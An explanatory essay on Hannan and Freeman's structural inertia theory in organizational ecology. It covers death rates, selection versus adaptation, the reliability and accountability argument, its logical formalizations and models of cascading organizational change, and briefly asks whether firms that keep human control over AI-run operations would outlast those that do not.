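# Structural inertia: why selection among organizations may favor those that resist change, and what that implies for human control of firms

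## Organizational populations, death rates and selection

Structural inertia theory is a sociological theory about why firms, unions, schools and other formal organizations change less readily than the world around them, and what happens when they try to change. The American sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman set it out in 1984 in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*. They claimed that organizations that perform reliably and can account for their actions are the most likely to survive, that these organizations are also hard to change, and that attempting fundamental change raises the risk of failure. The theory belongs to organizational ecology, whose researchers borrow models from population biology and human demography. They count the births and deaths of organizations and ask why some kinds become common while others vanish.

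Companies now give AI systems work that people used to do, and some may eventually run operations in which AI systems make both routine and consequential decisions. The theory raises two questions about this. Would such operations be reliable and accountable in the sense the theory requires? And would firms in which named people can still direct and stop what the firm does, and answer for it, outlive firms that have given this up? Both questions concern which kinds of firm survive, regardless of what individual managers prefer, so answering them requires some of the ecologists' vocabulary.

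### Populations and forms

An organizational population is all the organizations of one kind in one setting, such as American car makers. In practice, according to *Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David, 2008), researchers have grouped organizations that produce similar goods or services, use similar resources and have similar identities. Studies in the field typically span long periods. *The Ecology of Organizational Founding* (Hannan and Freeman, 1987), for example, covers American labor unions from 1836 to 1985.

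The members of an organizational population share a form. The field's founding article, Hannan and Freeman's *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), defined a form as a blueprint for organizational action, meaning the rules and procedures by which an organization turns inputs into outputs. An observer can infer the blueprint from the formal structure (charts, written rules), from who actually does what, or from the ways of organizing that members and relevant outsiders regard as right and proper.

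The idea of an organizational population is loosely modeled on the biological species. Organizations have no equivalent of the genes that biologists can use to separate one species from another, and Hannan and Freeman conceded that their populations are abstractions whose membership may change with the question under study. As a working test, they grouped organizations by common fate, meaning the extent to which the same shock would hurt them in similar ways.

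The death rate computed for an industry depends on which firms are counted as part of it. In *Organizational Ecology*, a review of the young field, Carroll (1984) cited one source that counted 180 companies in American car manufacturing over the whole period from 1903 to 1924, and another that counted more than 200 firms in the automobile industry in 1910 alone. The two counts cannot both be right under one definition of the industry.

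### Death rates, founding rates and the mix of forms

The death rate, or hazard of mortality, is the chance per unit of time that a surviving organization ceases to exist. If 50 of 1,000 firms die in a year, their death rate is about 5 percent a year. (Strictly, one should divide by the average number alive during the year, 975, which gives 5.1 percent.) At the same rate, 47 or 48 of the remaining 950 die the next year. About 600 of the original firms remain after ten years, and half are gone after thirteen and a half.

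Studies of organizational change usually report their results as multipliers on the death rate. If reorganizing raised the rate by half, 75 of every 1,000 reorganizing firms would die in a year instead of 50. If the higher rate persisted for ten years, about 460 of the original 1,000 would be left instead of 600.

Foundings need a different treatment because a new organization often has no obvious parent, as Hannan notes in an encyclopedia entry, *Organizations, Demography of*. Researchers therefore attribute foundings to the population as a whole and count new entrants per year.

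Founding and death rates can together change the mix of organizational forms even if no organization changes. Suppose a country has 500 cooperative banks and 500 commercial banks. Forty new banks of each kind open every year, and no bank ever converts. Cooperative banks die at 5 percent a year and commercial banks at 10 percent. After ten years there are about 620 cooperatives and 435 commercial banks. The numbers drift toward 800 and 400, where deaths offset foundings and the cooperatives' share has risen from half to two thirds. Ecologists use the term selection for a change in the mix of organizations that happens because people found some kinds more often or because some kinds die less often, whether or not anyone chooses among them.

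A theory can be right that one kind of firm outlives another and still leave open which kind will be more common, because that also depends on how many of each are founded. If 100 commercial banks opened each year in the same example, their number would settle at 1,000, and they would outnumber the cooperatives despite dying at twice the rate. Carroll thought that ecologists had made a mistake by treating mortality as the main driver of selection, when what matters is deaths relative to births. In 1983, he noted, California had roughly 1,600 private colleges and other schools beyond the secondary level, with about one new institution opening and one established institution failing every day. At that pace more than a fifth of them would disappear in a year with no change in the total.

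Counting organizations also ignores their size. Unlike an animal, a firm can grow almost without limit, so an organizational form may spread because one organization grows rather than because many appear. Hannan and Freeman acknowledged this problem in 1977 and left it largely to later research.

### Estimating a death rate from life histories

Researchers estimate these rates with event-history analysis, a set of statistical methods for data on when things happen. They need a life history of each organization in the population, recording when it began, when and how it ended if it has, and what changed in between. In his entry, Hannan insists on including small and insignificant organizations along with large and famous ones, since a sample of well-known firms would consist mostly of survivors. For small businesses, the histories can come from routine records. In *Organizational Mortality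 of Small Firms*, Preisendörfer and Voss used records of firms registering and de-registering in West Germany.

To measure death rates, researchers must decide when an organization begins and ends. Many attempts to start an organization never produce a working one, and Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, report that researchers usually count from when an organization begins to operate or formally incorporates. Endings are harder to classify because a company can end as an independent organization without failing, as when its owner sells a thriving business to a rival. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 percent of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for 8 percent. A death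 rate that counts all of these can mislead anyone who reads it as a failure rate.

Statisticians call the record of an organization that is still alive when a study ends censored, because the researcher knows only that it lived at least that long. Suppose a study follows three firms. One dies after two years, one dies after six, and the third is still operating when the study ends after twelve. Leaving out the survivor gives two deaths in eight firm-years, a death rate of 25 percent a year. Including it gives two deaths in twenty firm-years, or 10 percent a year. If the death rate is constant, the standard estimate is the number of deaths divided by the total time at risk, including the survivor's twelve years.

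The bias is large in real data too. When Daepp and colleagues used only firms that were born and died within their window, they estimated a half-life (the time for half of a cohort to die) of about seven years. When they also counted the censored firms, 6,873 of which were still alive at the end, the estimate rose to about ten years. They found that the death rate was roughly constant with age, but they studied only listed companies and measured age from entry into the stock-market records, not from founding.

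Event-history models also let the rate depend on an organization's features, such as its age, its size, or whether it has reorganized. A firm that reorganizes in its tenth year counts as unchanged until then and as changed afterward. If a researcher instead sorted firms by whether they had ever reorganized, the reorganizers would look safer than they were, because a firm has to survive long enough to reorganize. The encyclopedia entry *Event History Analysis* rates the method as perhaps the best non-experimental way to study causes, but grants that its ability to untangle them is by no means unequivocal.

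### Adaptation or selection

Suppose most firms in an industry are organized one way in 1950 and another way in 1980. The old firms may have reorganized, or they may have died and been replaced by new firms organized the new way. A snapshot of the industry at each date would not show which happened.

When Hannan and Freeman wrote in 1977, most theorists held an adaptation view, in which managers, or whichever coalition dominates an organization, scan the environment for threats and opportunities, work out a strategy and adjust the structure to match. Hannan had trouble believing this. According to an account by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002), he wondered why failure is so common if organizations are so malleable.

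The 1977 article accepted that leaders plan and organizations adapt, but argued that adaptation is too constrained to explain most of the variety among organizations. Some of the constraints are internal. Money sunk in plant and specialized staff is hard to move to other uses, and leaders hear only part of what goes on below them. Reorganization redistributes resources, so the losers resist at once, while the benefits are general and slow to arrive. Once agreements about who does what become norms, some options are never raised. For example, few research universities with falling enrolment would seriously consider giving up teaching.

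Other constraints come from outside the organization. Law and taxes make it costly to enter some markets and to leave others. Information about the environment is most expensive in turbulent conditions, when an organization needs it most. An organization can lose legitimacy if it changes in ways that violate outsiders' expectations. There is also a problem of collective rationality, because a strategy that would be profitable for one firm may not be once all its competitors adopt it.

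If organizations mostly stay as they are, competition does the sorting. Hannan and Freeman took their model of it from population biology, where it goes by the name of the Lotka–Volterra equations. For two forms with $X_1$ and $X_2$ organizations, the first grows according to

$$\frac{dX_1}{dt} = r_1 X_1 \left(\frac{k_1 - X_1 - \alpha_{12} X_2}{k_1}\right)$$

Here $k_1$ is the carrying capacity, the number of organizations of the first form that the environment could support without the second form. The growth rate when the population is well below $k_1$ is $r_1$, and $\alpha_{12}$ measures how much of the first form's capacity each organization of the second form uses up. The equation for the second form is the same with the subscripts swapped.

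Suppose the two forms depend on exactly the same customers, workers and money, so that each $\alpha$ equals 1, and the environment can support 600 organizations of the first form or 500 of the second. Once the total reaches 500, the second form stops growing. The first still has room to grow and pushes the total past 500, so the second shrinks until none is left. The better-suited form has replaced the other, and again no organization has had to change.

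Singh and Lumsden summarize the classical position that organizations come under strong inertial pressures once founded, and that populations change largely through foundings and dissolutions. In 1983, Astley and Van de Ven's *Central perspective and debates in organization theory* listed the dispute over this position among six debates that ran through the field.

In their 1984 article, Hannan and Freeman distinguished three positions. Population ecology attributes most of the variety among organizations to the creation of new organizations and forms and the replacement of old ones. Rational adaptation theories attribute it to changes that individual organizations design in response to threats and opportunities. Random transformation theories hold that organizations change their structures mainly for internal reasons, and that these changes are only loosely connected to what their leaders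 want or what the environment demands. Evidence that organizations adapt must therefore show that their changes are useful, not only that they change often.

Hannan and Freeman pointed out that the contrast between adaptation and selection depends on the level of analysis. When one kind of firm replaces another in an economy, the economy has adapted through selection among its firms. The dispute is well defined only once we specify what is supposed to adapt, which in this literature is the individual organization.

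The loudest critic, the sociologist Charles Perrow, argued that large organizations are the ones that matter, that they rarely die, and that society does not let schools and garbage collectors go out of business. Carroll replied that Perrow was wrong about schools, noting that 412 of the 516 colleges founded in 16 American states between the years before the Civil War and 1927 had died. For large firms, Carroll cited Hannan and Freeman, who found that only 53.6 percent of the companies on the 1955 Fortune 500 list were still there in the same form in 1975. But a company can leave the list because it merged or because others outgrew it, so this figure measures turnover among the largest companies, not their death rate. Perrow's point still holds in a weaker form, since selection by outright failure is easier to observe among small organizations than among very large ones.

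The stronger inertia is, the more selection rather than adaptation explains the mix of organizations. In 1977 Hannan and Freeman largely assumed that inertia was strong, based on their list of constraints on change. In 1984 they allowed that organizations had more room to adapt, especially in their less central features, and proposed that selection itself produces inertia.

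## Why selection favors reliable, accountable and inert organizations

Hannan and Freeman's 1984 argument that selection produces inertia starts from what people want from organizations. Its core is three assumptions and a theorem. In plain words:

- **Assumption 1.** In modern societies, selection favors organizational forms that perform reliably and can account for what they do.
- **Assumption 2.** An organization can be reliable and accountable only if its structure is highly reproducible, meaning that its roles, authority and communication can be nearly the same today as yesterday.
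- **Assumption 3.** High reproducibility creates strong pressure against change.
- **Theorem 1.** In modern societies, selection therefore favors organizations whose structures have high inertia.

### Reliability

Hannan and Freeman first asked why organizations are so common, when people could do much of the same work by contracting with one another or forming temporary teams. Economists had usually answered that organizations are more efficient. Hannan and Freeman thought that organizations were especially able to produce a collective product of a given quality repeatedly. Clients, investors and prospective members who face uncertainty may value this reliability more than efficiency, and may pay a lot to know that something of a certain minimum quality will be available when they need it.

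Reliability here means low variance in quality, including timeliness, so an organization can be reliable but mediocre. Hannan and Freeman expected the quality of a job to vary less across organizations than across ad hoc groups, and less over time within one organization than within one ad hoc group.

A made-up example shows how variance can matter more than the average. Form A delivers work with an average quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, while Form B averages 110 with a standard deviation of 20. Quality follows a bell curve in both cases, and clients leave when a job falls below 85. That cutoff is three standard deviations below A's average but only 1.25 below B's, so A falls short in about 0.14 percent of jobs and B in about 10.6 percent. Over ten jobs, a client has a 1.3 percent chance of at least one failure with A and a 67 percent chance with B. B would therefore lose most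 clients who order ten jobs, even though its work would be better than A's in about 69 of 100 head-to-head comparisons.

### Accountability

An accountable organization can document how it used its resources and reconstruct the sequence of decisions, rules and actions that led to a particular outcome. Hannan and Freeman attributed the demand for accountability to the norms of rationality that pervade modern societies, a theme they took from Max Weber. Powerful actors such as governments, banks and other large organizations tend to back organizations that at least appear to follow these norms.

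To be accountable in Hannan and Freeman's sense, an organization only has to give an internally consistent account in which appropriate rules and procedures existed and led to rational decisions. The account need not tell members or the public the truth about where the money went or how some debacle came about. For example, if a patient dies unexpectedly and the chart, the protocol and the signatures are consistent, the hospital can account for the death even if nobody recorded the real cause. On this definition, selection favors truthful accounts only to the extent that false ones are harder to keep consistent or easier to expose.

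Hannan and Freeman expected the demand for accountability to be especially strong when an organization is being founded and when its resources shrink. While founders are still gathering resources, recruits want assurance that the organization will manage their careers sensibly, and investors want assurance about their money. Hannan and Freeman's example was the American profession of public accounting, which arose because British investors in American railroads wanted such assurance. When resources shrink, members and clients who tolerated waste in good years stop tolerating it because the organization is cutting budgets and services.

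Some kinds of organization face strong demands all the time. Hannan and Freeman listed four conditions:

- The organization makes symbolic products or products loaded with information, such as education or branded goods.
- There is substantial risk, as in medical care.
- The organization typically has long-term relations with its employees or clients.
- Its purposes are highly political.

They meant the theory to apply especially under these conditions, though they also thought demands for accountability were strong nearly everywhere and growing. They supported Assumption 1 with reasoning and examples like these but did not estimate death rates for more and less accountable organizations.

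The assumption also combines reliability and accountability, though an organization can have one without the other. A furniture workshop can make excellent chairs for decades without keeping usable books, and a licensing office with complete files can take three days over one application and three months over the next. If selection favors forms that have both properties, lacking one might still reduce the chance of survival much more than lacking the other, and the 1984 argument does not establish which matters more.

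### Why reproducible structures resist change

To deliver the same quality repeatedly, an organization has to keep nearly the same structure from day to day. Hannan and Freeman thought it unlikely that members who renegotiated the structure daily would keep agreeing on the same one. They argued that organizations instead reproduce their structures through institutionalization and standardized routines.

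Institutionalization means that members take the organization's purposes and lines of authority for granted. This makes collective action much easier, since nobody has to argue for them again. But members often come to value the organization for its own sake, and then a proposal to rearrange it becomes a moral and political issue as well as a technical one. Opponents defend the status quo on principle, and even when they lose, they delay the change considerably.

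Routines are patterns of activity that an organization's members and units can call up repeatedly. Hannan and Freeman borrowed from the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter the idea that an organization's routines are its memory, the set of things it can do collectively without working them out again. Routines decay when they are not used, so an organization cannot easily keep alternative ways of working in reserve.

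Some organizations seem to switch structures at will. Armies have peacetime and wartime structures, and labor unions gear up for a strike and then go back to ordinary bargaining. Hannan and Freeman replied that these organizations switch fairly mechanically between several routines, and that their inertia lies in the set of routines and the rules for switching. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can always say that an organization that changed smoothly was following a higher-level routine.

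Another objection to Assumption 2 is that an organization can be reliable without a highly reproducible structure. A factory could rearrange its teams every month and still ship uniform goods if it inspected every item and scrapped the bad ones. Inspection is itself a stable routine, but it is the only part that would have to stay the same. How much of a structure must be reproducible for its output to be reliable is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a bottling plant and a law firm.

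### Inertia relative to the environment

Hannan and Freeman defined structural inertia by comparing how fast organizations of some kind typically change their core features (goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy) with how fast the relevant environment changes. Inertia is high when reorganization is much slower than environmental change, so organizations can change often and still have high inertia. The degree of inertia depends on how quickly members learn about a change outside and how readily the structure responds once they decide to act.

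The same firm can be inert in one industry and flexible in another. Hannan and Freeman's example was semiconductors, where technology had changed so fast over the previous twenty years that firms that would have seemed remarkably flexible elsewhere could not reorganize in time. New competitors are part of the environment too. If an existing firm needs two years to reorganize and entrepreneurs can build a new one in six months, the newcomers will take new opportunities first, but if starting a firm takes five years, the existing firm will usually get there before them. Anything that makes it faster to found organizations therefore raises the relative inertia of existing ones, even if they haven't changed.

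Applying the definition requires measuring how fast an organization changes. Hannan, Le Mens and Pólos (2015), in *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, treated each organization as a point in a space of possible architectures and defined its speed of change as the distance it moves divided by the time it takes. A firm that moves a distance of 3 in two years has a speed of 1.5 a year. If the architecture best suited to its market moves 4 a year, the firm falls further behind each year even though it is reorganizing. They described age-related inertia as a growing limit on this speed as organizations get older, and modeled one possible cause, a cultural resistance to change that develops as members are exposed to the organization's existing features.

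The relative definition requires measuring how fast the environment changes as well as how fast firms do, and researchers who study different industries have no common unit for environmental change. In practice, researchers can easily show that one firm changes more slowly than another, but showing that a whole class of firms changes more slowly than its environment is much harder.

### Inertia as a by-product

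Hannan and Freeman argued in 1984 that selection favors reliable and accountable organizations. Reliability and accountability require reproducible structures, which are hard to change. Inertia is therefore a by-product of selection and does not itself help an organization survive. Hannan and Freeman connected this with a more general evolutionary claim that selection tends to favor stable systems.

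Inertia that arises as a by-product of reliability can harm an organization when conditions change. In the example above, A was safer than B because clients wanted only 85. Suppose clients get used to better work and raise their minimum. At about 96.7, both forms fall short in about a quarter of jobs. At 100, A falls short half the time and B about 31 percent of the time, so A loses clients faster than B even though it is as reliable as before. A would now benefit from raising its average quality, but the routines and settled expectations that kept its work consistent also make that average hard to raise.

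High reliability therefore protects an organization when the minimum its audience will accept is well below what the organization usually delivers. Where clients want only the best, variance helps, because an erratic producer will sometimes be the best and a consistent one with a lower average almost never will. Assumption 1 is more plausible for banks, hospitals and airlines than for film studios or drug discovery companies.

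Hannan and Freeman acknowledged that the theorem also requires some organizations in the initial population to have highly reproducible structures already, and selection pressure strong enough to sort them from the rest. In a population that starts with 500 inert and 500 flexible organizations and has no foundings, the inert share rises from 50 to 63 percent in ten years if the inert ones die at 5 percent a year and the flexible ones at 10 percent. If the flexible ones die at 5.5 percent instead, the inert share rises only to 51 percent. Selection would still favor inertia, but the effect would be hard to see and other influences could easily outweigh it.

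The sociologists Ahrne and Papakostas (2001), in *Inertia and innovation*, give a reason to think that selection is often weak. They argue that new organizations do not destroy old ones but add new forms alongside them, so society becomes more and more crowded with organizations. They regard inertia as a precondition for innovation, not an obstacle to it. If they are right, inert old organizations may survive even though selection has not removed their flexible competitors. This is close to Perrow's complaint about schools and garbage collectors, though Carroll's count of dead colleges suggests that the strength of selection differs between populations of organizations.

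Hannan and Freeman limited the claim to modern societies, reasoning that accountability matters only where investors, officials and courts expect organizations to justify what they do by rules and records. A merchant house that depends on the favor of a prince has less need of such records. Reliability probably matters in more settings than accountability, since customers everywhere dislike late or spoiled goods, but the 1984 argument does not treat the two separately.

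### Does the theorem follow from the assumptions?

The 1984 article states its assumptions and theorems explicitly, which made it a good candidate for translation into formal logic. In *A Logical Approach to Formalizing Organizational Ecology*, Péli, Bruggeman and colleagues (1994) translated the inertia theory into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "not" and "if". They wanted to check whether the argument was consistent and to derive new hypotheses from it.

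The formal versions of the assumptions compare pairs of organizations. Write $RA$ for an organization's level of reliability and accountability, and $S$ for its chance of survival. Assumption 1 becomes

$$RA(y,t_2) > RA(x,t_1) \;\rightarrow\; S(y,t_2) > S(x,t_1)$$

for any two organizations $x$ and $y$ at any times $t_1$ and $t_2$. This is much stronger than a tendency. It allows no exceptions and has no restriction to one industry, so a more reliable hospital in 1980 must have a better chance of survival than a less reliable brewery in 1900. It also makes reliability and accountability a single quantity, so the chair workshop and the licensing office from earlier each get one score. And it concerns survival only, leaving out the foundings that, as Carroll insisted, are the other half of selection.

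The translation exposed a gap in the reasoning. In the verbal theory, reliability and accountability lead to survival. They also require reproducibility, which in turn generates inertia:

$$\text{survival} \;\Leftarrow\; \text{reliability and accountability} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{reproducibility} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{inertia}$$

These arrows imply that a more reliable organization is also more inert. Theorem 1 requires an inference in the opposite direction, from more inertia to better survival, but no chain of arrows starts at inertia. An organization might be inert because of a rigid labor contract or a stubborn owner, and also be unreliable. The three assumptions allow for such an organization and don't imply that it will survive.

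*A Logical Approach to Computational Theory Building* (Kamps, 2000), a dissertation with Hannan on its reading committee, explains how the 1994 reconstruction repaired the argument. The reconstruction made Assumptions 2 and 3 run both ways, so that more reproducible organizations must also be more reliable and accountable, and more inert organizations must also be more reproducible, at least while they are not reorganizing. Inertia then implies reproducibility, which implies reliability and accountability, which in turn favor survival. But this makes inertia, reproducibility and reliability equivalent for organizations that are not reorganizing, so an organization that ranks higher on one ranks higher on all three. Kamps notes that Hannan and Freeman did not intend this, and concludes that the qualifications needed for a sound derivation narrow the theory's scope considerably.

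Without the repair, a weaker version of the theorem can still hold as a claim about averages. Suppose that of 100 organizations, 30 are reliable and therefore inert, 30 are inert but unreliable, and 40 are flexible and unreliable. Reliable organizations die at 5 percent a year and unreliable ones at 10 percent. The inert organizations then have an average death rate of 7.5 percent, against 10 percent for the flexible ones. Selection favors inertia because every reliable organization is inert, even though inertia does not help the unreliable half of the inert group. But if inertia harms unreliable organizations, so that the 30 inert and unreliable ones die at 15 percent, the inert group's average rises to 10 percent and its advantage disappears. Whether this version holds therefore depends on how many organizations are inert for reasons unrelated to reliability, and on how much their inertia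 hurts them.

The formal version also had unexpected consequences. Kamps used a computer program to derive seventeen theorems from seven assumptions and twelve background premises in the 1994 reconstruction. One was that larger organizations survive better, which Hannan and Freeman had introduced as a separate assumption. Another was that an organization cannot shrink without reorganizing. In the theory, larger organizations are more inert than smaller ones of the same class, and an organization becomes more inert over time unless it reorganizes. An organization that shrank without reorganizing would therefore be both less inert than before, because it was smaller, and more inert, because it was older, which is a contradiction.

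This is an odd result, since a firm can surely let five of its hundred clerks retire without replacing them and carry on as before. Kamps thought the translation was adequate and the problem lay in the 1984 theory, in which "reorganization" has to cover far more than the word usually means. A simpler response would be to treat the assumptions about size and age as tendencies with exceptions.

Hannan himself returned to the problem in *Back to inertia* (Péli, Pólos and Hannan, 2000). The three judged that the 1994 formalization did not reflect the original argument well, and they offered two alternatives. Both use only information in the original statement of the theory and derive the inertia theorem from much weaker premises. So the equivalence that troubled Kamps is a feature of one formalization, and the verbal argument does not require it.

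But the two alternatives are based on different interpretations of how inertia accumulates, and they diverge once other sociological ideas are added. The test case was the liability of newness, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's idea that young organizations die at higher rates than old ones. Modest extensions of the two models led to contrary conclusions about how death rates change with age. *Back to inertia* concludes that even a faithful formalization usually involves some unacknowledged theory building. The 1984 text is compatible with theories that make different predictions.

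### Inertia in a closed population

*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) gives Theorem 1 a more precise form. The paper studies architectural inertia, a persistent resistance to changing an organization's architecture. Its main theorem is that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population, meaning one that no new organizations enter.

Suppose there are five levels of inertia, with 100 organizations at each. The least inert reorganize often, and every reorganization is risky, so 10 percent of them die each year. The annual death rate falls to 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent at the higher levels. After ten years, about 35, 43, 54, 66 and 82 organizations remain. The median organization was at the third level at the start and is now at the fourth, although no organization has become more inert. In this example, inert organizations last longer because they avoid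 the harm that comes from changing, not because they are more reliable.

The other main theorems are that selection for inertia intensifies with intricacy and with structural opacity. Intricacy is roughly how far an organization's units depend on one another, so that a change in one forces changes in others. Structural opacity is how poorly the people who start a change can foresee those connections. Both results make sense if inertia is an advantage because it avoids harmful changes. When the consequences of a change are extensive and hard to foresee, leaders will underestimate how long it will take and what it will cost, and will start changes they should have avoided.

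However, selection for inertia decreases with cultural asperity, the degree to which an organization's culture rules out particular architectures. This is less intuitive, because a restrictive culture should make change more painful. But it may also keep flexible organizations from attempting changes, so that they differ less from inert ones and selection has less variation to act on.

Because the theorem applies only to a closed population, it predicts that old survivors will be more inert than the group they started with, but not that industries will become more inert as they age. If entrepreneurs keep founding flexible organizations fast enough, median inertia across the whole industry can stay the same or fall while it rises within every cohort.

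Hannan and his coauthors also changed the kind of logic they used. In first-order logic, a theorem that follows from some premises still follows when you add more. Pólos and Hannan (2005) argued that conclusions in a theory like this one are only presumptions, which a researcher may have to withdraw when assumptions are added and cannot simply use as premises for the next argument. On this reading, a researcher who knows only that a population is closed should expect its median inertia to rise, but would have good reason to expect something else after learning that a new technology is about to make every existing architecture in the industry unworkable.

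## Core and peripheral features, and how one change sets off others

In 1984, Hannan and Freeman divided an organization's features into a core, where they expected change to be rare and risky, and a periphery, where they expected it to be much easier. Firms change suppliers, prices and office layouts all the time, for example, and few fail as a result.

### The four core features

Their core has four features, in rough order from the most constrained to the least:

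1. Stated goals, which give an organization its legitimacy and help it obtain other resources.
2. Forms of authority within the organization, and the terms of exchange between the organization and its members.
3. Core technology, especially where it takes the form of capital investment, infrastructure and members' skills.
4. Marketing strategy in a broad sense, meaning the kinds of clients the organization serves and the ways it attracts resources.

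The order implies that a church hospital should find it easier to market itself to a new kind of patient than to give up its religious mission and run for profit. Authority ranks near the top, so handing managers' authority to AI systems would count as a core change.

These four features are core because an organization uses them to obtain resources. People give money to a famine charity because of its stated goal. Employees accept orders because they know roughly who may give them and what they get in return. Lenders finance a steel mill because they expect it to go on making steel, and its customers plan around what it sells. If one of the features changes, these people have a reason to reconsider. Hannan and Freeman concluded that an organization's starting position on the four features commits it to a long-term strategy and to a particular kind of dependence on its environment. They also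 proposed classifying organizations into forms by these features, so a firm that changes its core may be turning into a different kind of organization.

Peripheral features include organization charts and particular exchanges with outsiders, such as a supply contract. Hannan and Freeman thought these features were easier to change because attempts to do so meet little moral or political opposition and do not raise basic questions about what the organization is.

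They illustrated the distinction with the university. Textbooks change constantly, mostly in ways that keep teaching up to date. But replacing a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training would be extremely difficult, because the curriculum represents the university's identity and underlies how it distributes resources. A new physics textbook doesn't affect a classics professor, who could lose a job and a budget if the university turned to accounting and nursing.

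### An ad hoc list

The curriculum is not on the list of four. It could fall under goals, because it expresses what the university is for, under core technology, because it determines which skills the staff need, or under marketing strategy, because it determines which students apply. This kind of ambiguity caused trouble in research. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, in *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), called the 1984 approach ad hoc and underdeveloped. They noted that researchers testing the theory had claimed a very wide variety of features as core, and that the list gave them too little guidance.

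If the core is loosely defined, the theory is hard to refute, because a defender can call a feature core if death rates rise after it changes and peripheral if they do not. A fair test requires researchers to classify the feature before they know the result. Hannan and colleagues still judged that research on core change and mortality generally supported the theory's basic insights.

They also thought that researchers had taken the wrong lesson from the 1984 article. They now thought its explanation of why the curriculum is core, based on identity and the distribution of resources, was more useful than the four named features. And they gave up the assumption that changes in formal structure are relatively unimportant.

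They proposed looking at how many further changes a change causes, instead of using the list. A new physics textbook requires one lecturer to revise some notes, while a new curriculum requires the university to hire and dismiss staff, rewrite its admission rules and reallocate its budgets and buildings, and each of these changes may force others. On this view, the difference between core and periphery is one of degree. In an earlier draft, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002) had called a change significant when it prompts other changes, and had applied the idea to an organization's culture as well as its formal architecture.

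### Complexity in the 1984 theory

The 1984 article already contained a rough version of this idea. It used the term "complexity" for the pattern of links among an organization's subunits. Hannan and Freeman followed the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon in treating hierarchies, in which small units sit inside larger ones, as simple. In a hierarchy, a unit can change without disturbing anything outside its own branch. When links cut across branches, more units have to adjust, and their adjustments may in turn disturb the unit that changed first.

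The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Assumption 9: the longer a reorganization lasts, the higher the death rate of the organization attempting it.
- Assumption 10: complexity increases the expected duration of reorganization.
- Theorem 5: complexity increases the risk of death due to reorganization.

The theorem covers only the risk that comes from reorganizing, so it does not imply that complexity harms an organization that never reorganizes.

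Hannan and Freeman's verbal account of complexity separates hierarchies from tangled structures, but it cannot rank two hierarchies. The 2003 model gives each hierarchy a complexity score, so it can compare, for example, a head office with twenty branches directly beneath it and a firm with twenty layers of command.

### How a cascade works

Hannan and colleagues used General Motors as their example. In 1920 the company adopted a new structure based on a plan called the "Organization Study". Alfred Sloan, who later ran the company, wrote in his memoir that the plan was meant to steer between pure centralization and pure decentralization. Nobody could have deduced from the plan which matters would stay with the divisions and which the company would coordinate, or where policy ended and administration began. The company worked these out afterwards, and had to change its product policy, coordination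 mechanisms and financial policy to fit the new structure.

It is hard to say whether this was a core change under the 1984 distinction, because it altered authority, which is core, by redrawing the organization chart, which is peripheral. It was clearly a major change if the test is how many other changes it set off.

The 2003 model represents an organization's architecture, meaning its formal structure and governance, as a code. "Code" here means both a blueprint, as in the genetic code, and a set of rules of conduct, as in the penal code. The code determines which forms of authority, accounting principles, pay policies and so on are acceptable in each unit of the organization. Some units can impose rules on others through lines of authority or the flow of work. The model covers only rules whose observed violation brings strong sanctions.

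Suppose a retailer's head office decides to close its books every month instead of every quarter. The sales department calculates bonuses from quarterly figures, so its previously compliant bonus scheme now breaks the rules, even though the department has changed nothing. Hannan and colleagues call this an induced violation. If sales moves to monthly bonuses, that may in turn put the shops in violation, because they plan staffing by the quarter. The cascade ends when the last affected unit complies without causing a violation in another.

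Cascades can last longer than necessary because units settle for the first fix they find. The sales department takes the monthly accounts as given and adopts the first adjustment that restores compliance, even if a different one would not have required the shops to change. Someone could propose undoing the original change at any step, but that may already be extremely difficult.

Forgotten rules can also extend a cascade, because many rules have no effect until some condition holds. A firm may require every team of more than fifty people to have its own safety officer, and if all its teams have been smaller than that for years, nobody may remember the rule. Merging two teams of thirty makes the rule apply again and creates a violation that nobody foresaw.

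### The expected length of a cascade

An observer cannot know in advance exactly which rules a change will upset, so the model uses probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that a change in one unit induces a violation in a unit directly beneath it. The model gives every pair of linked units in an organization the same $p$, which is high in tightly coupled organizations and low in loosely coupled ones. The centrality of a unit $u$ is then

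$$c(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^k \, n_k(u)$$

where $n_k(u)$ is the number of routes of $k$ steps that lead from $u$ to other units along the lines of constraint. (In matrix form, the list of all the centralities is $\sum_k p^k R^k \mathbf{1}$, where $R$ has a 1 wherever the row's unit directly constrains the column's unit and a 0 elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.) A change travels all the way along a route of $k$ steps with probability $p^k$, so the sum is the expected number of induced violations in a cascade that starts at $u$.

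Units also differ in how long they take to put a violation right. Hannan and colleagues call the typical time an organization's viscosity, $\tau$, by analogy with the difference between stirring honey and stirring water. Theorem 1 combines the two quantities. If a change starts in unit $u$, the expected total time that the organization spends reorganizing is

$$E[D] = \tau \, c(u)$$

This total adds up the time each affected unit spends reorganizing, even when several do so at once. It measures the amount of disruption, and it can be much larger than the calendar time.

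The 2003 paper compares three ways of connecting three units, which can be thought of as head office, finance and sales. In the flat structure, head office constrains finance and sales, which do not constrain each other. In the chain, head office constrains finance, and finance constrains sales. In the cross-linked structure, head office constrains finance and sales, and finance also constrains sales. The table shows the results for an induction probability of 0.5 and a viscosity of 4 months.

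| Structure | Centrality of head office | Reorganizing time if head office starts the change | Mean centrality of the three units | Reorganizing time if any unit is equally likely to start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $2p$ = 1.00 | 4 months | 0.33 | 1.3 months |
| Chain | $p + p^2$ = 0.75 | 3 months | 0.42 | 1.7 months |
| Cross-linked | $2p + p^2$ = 1.25 | 5 months | 0.58 | 2.3 months |

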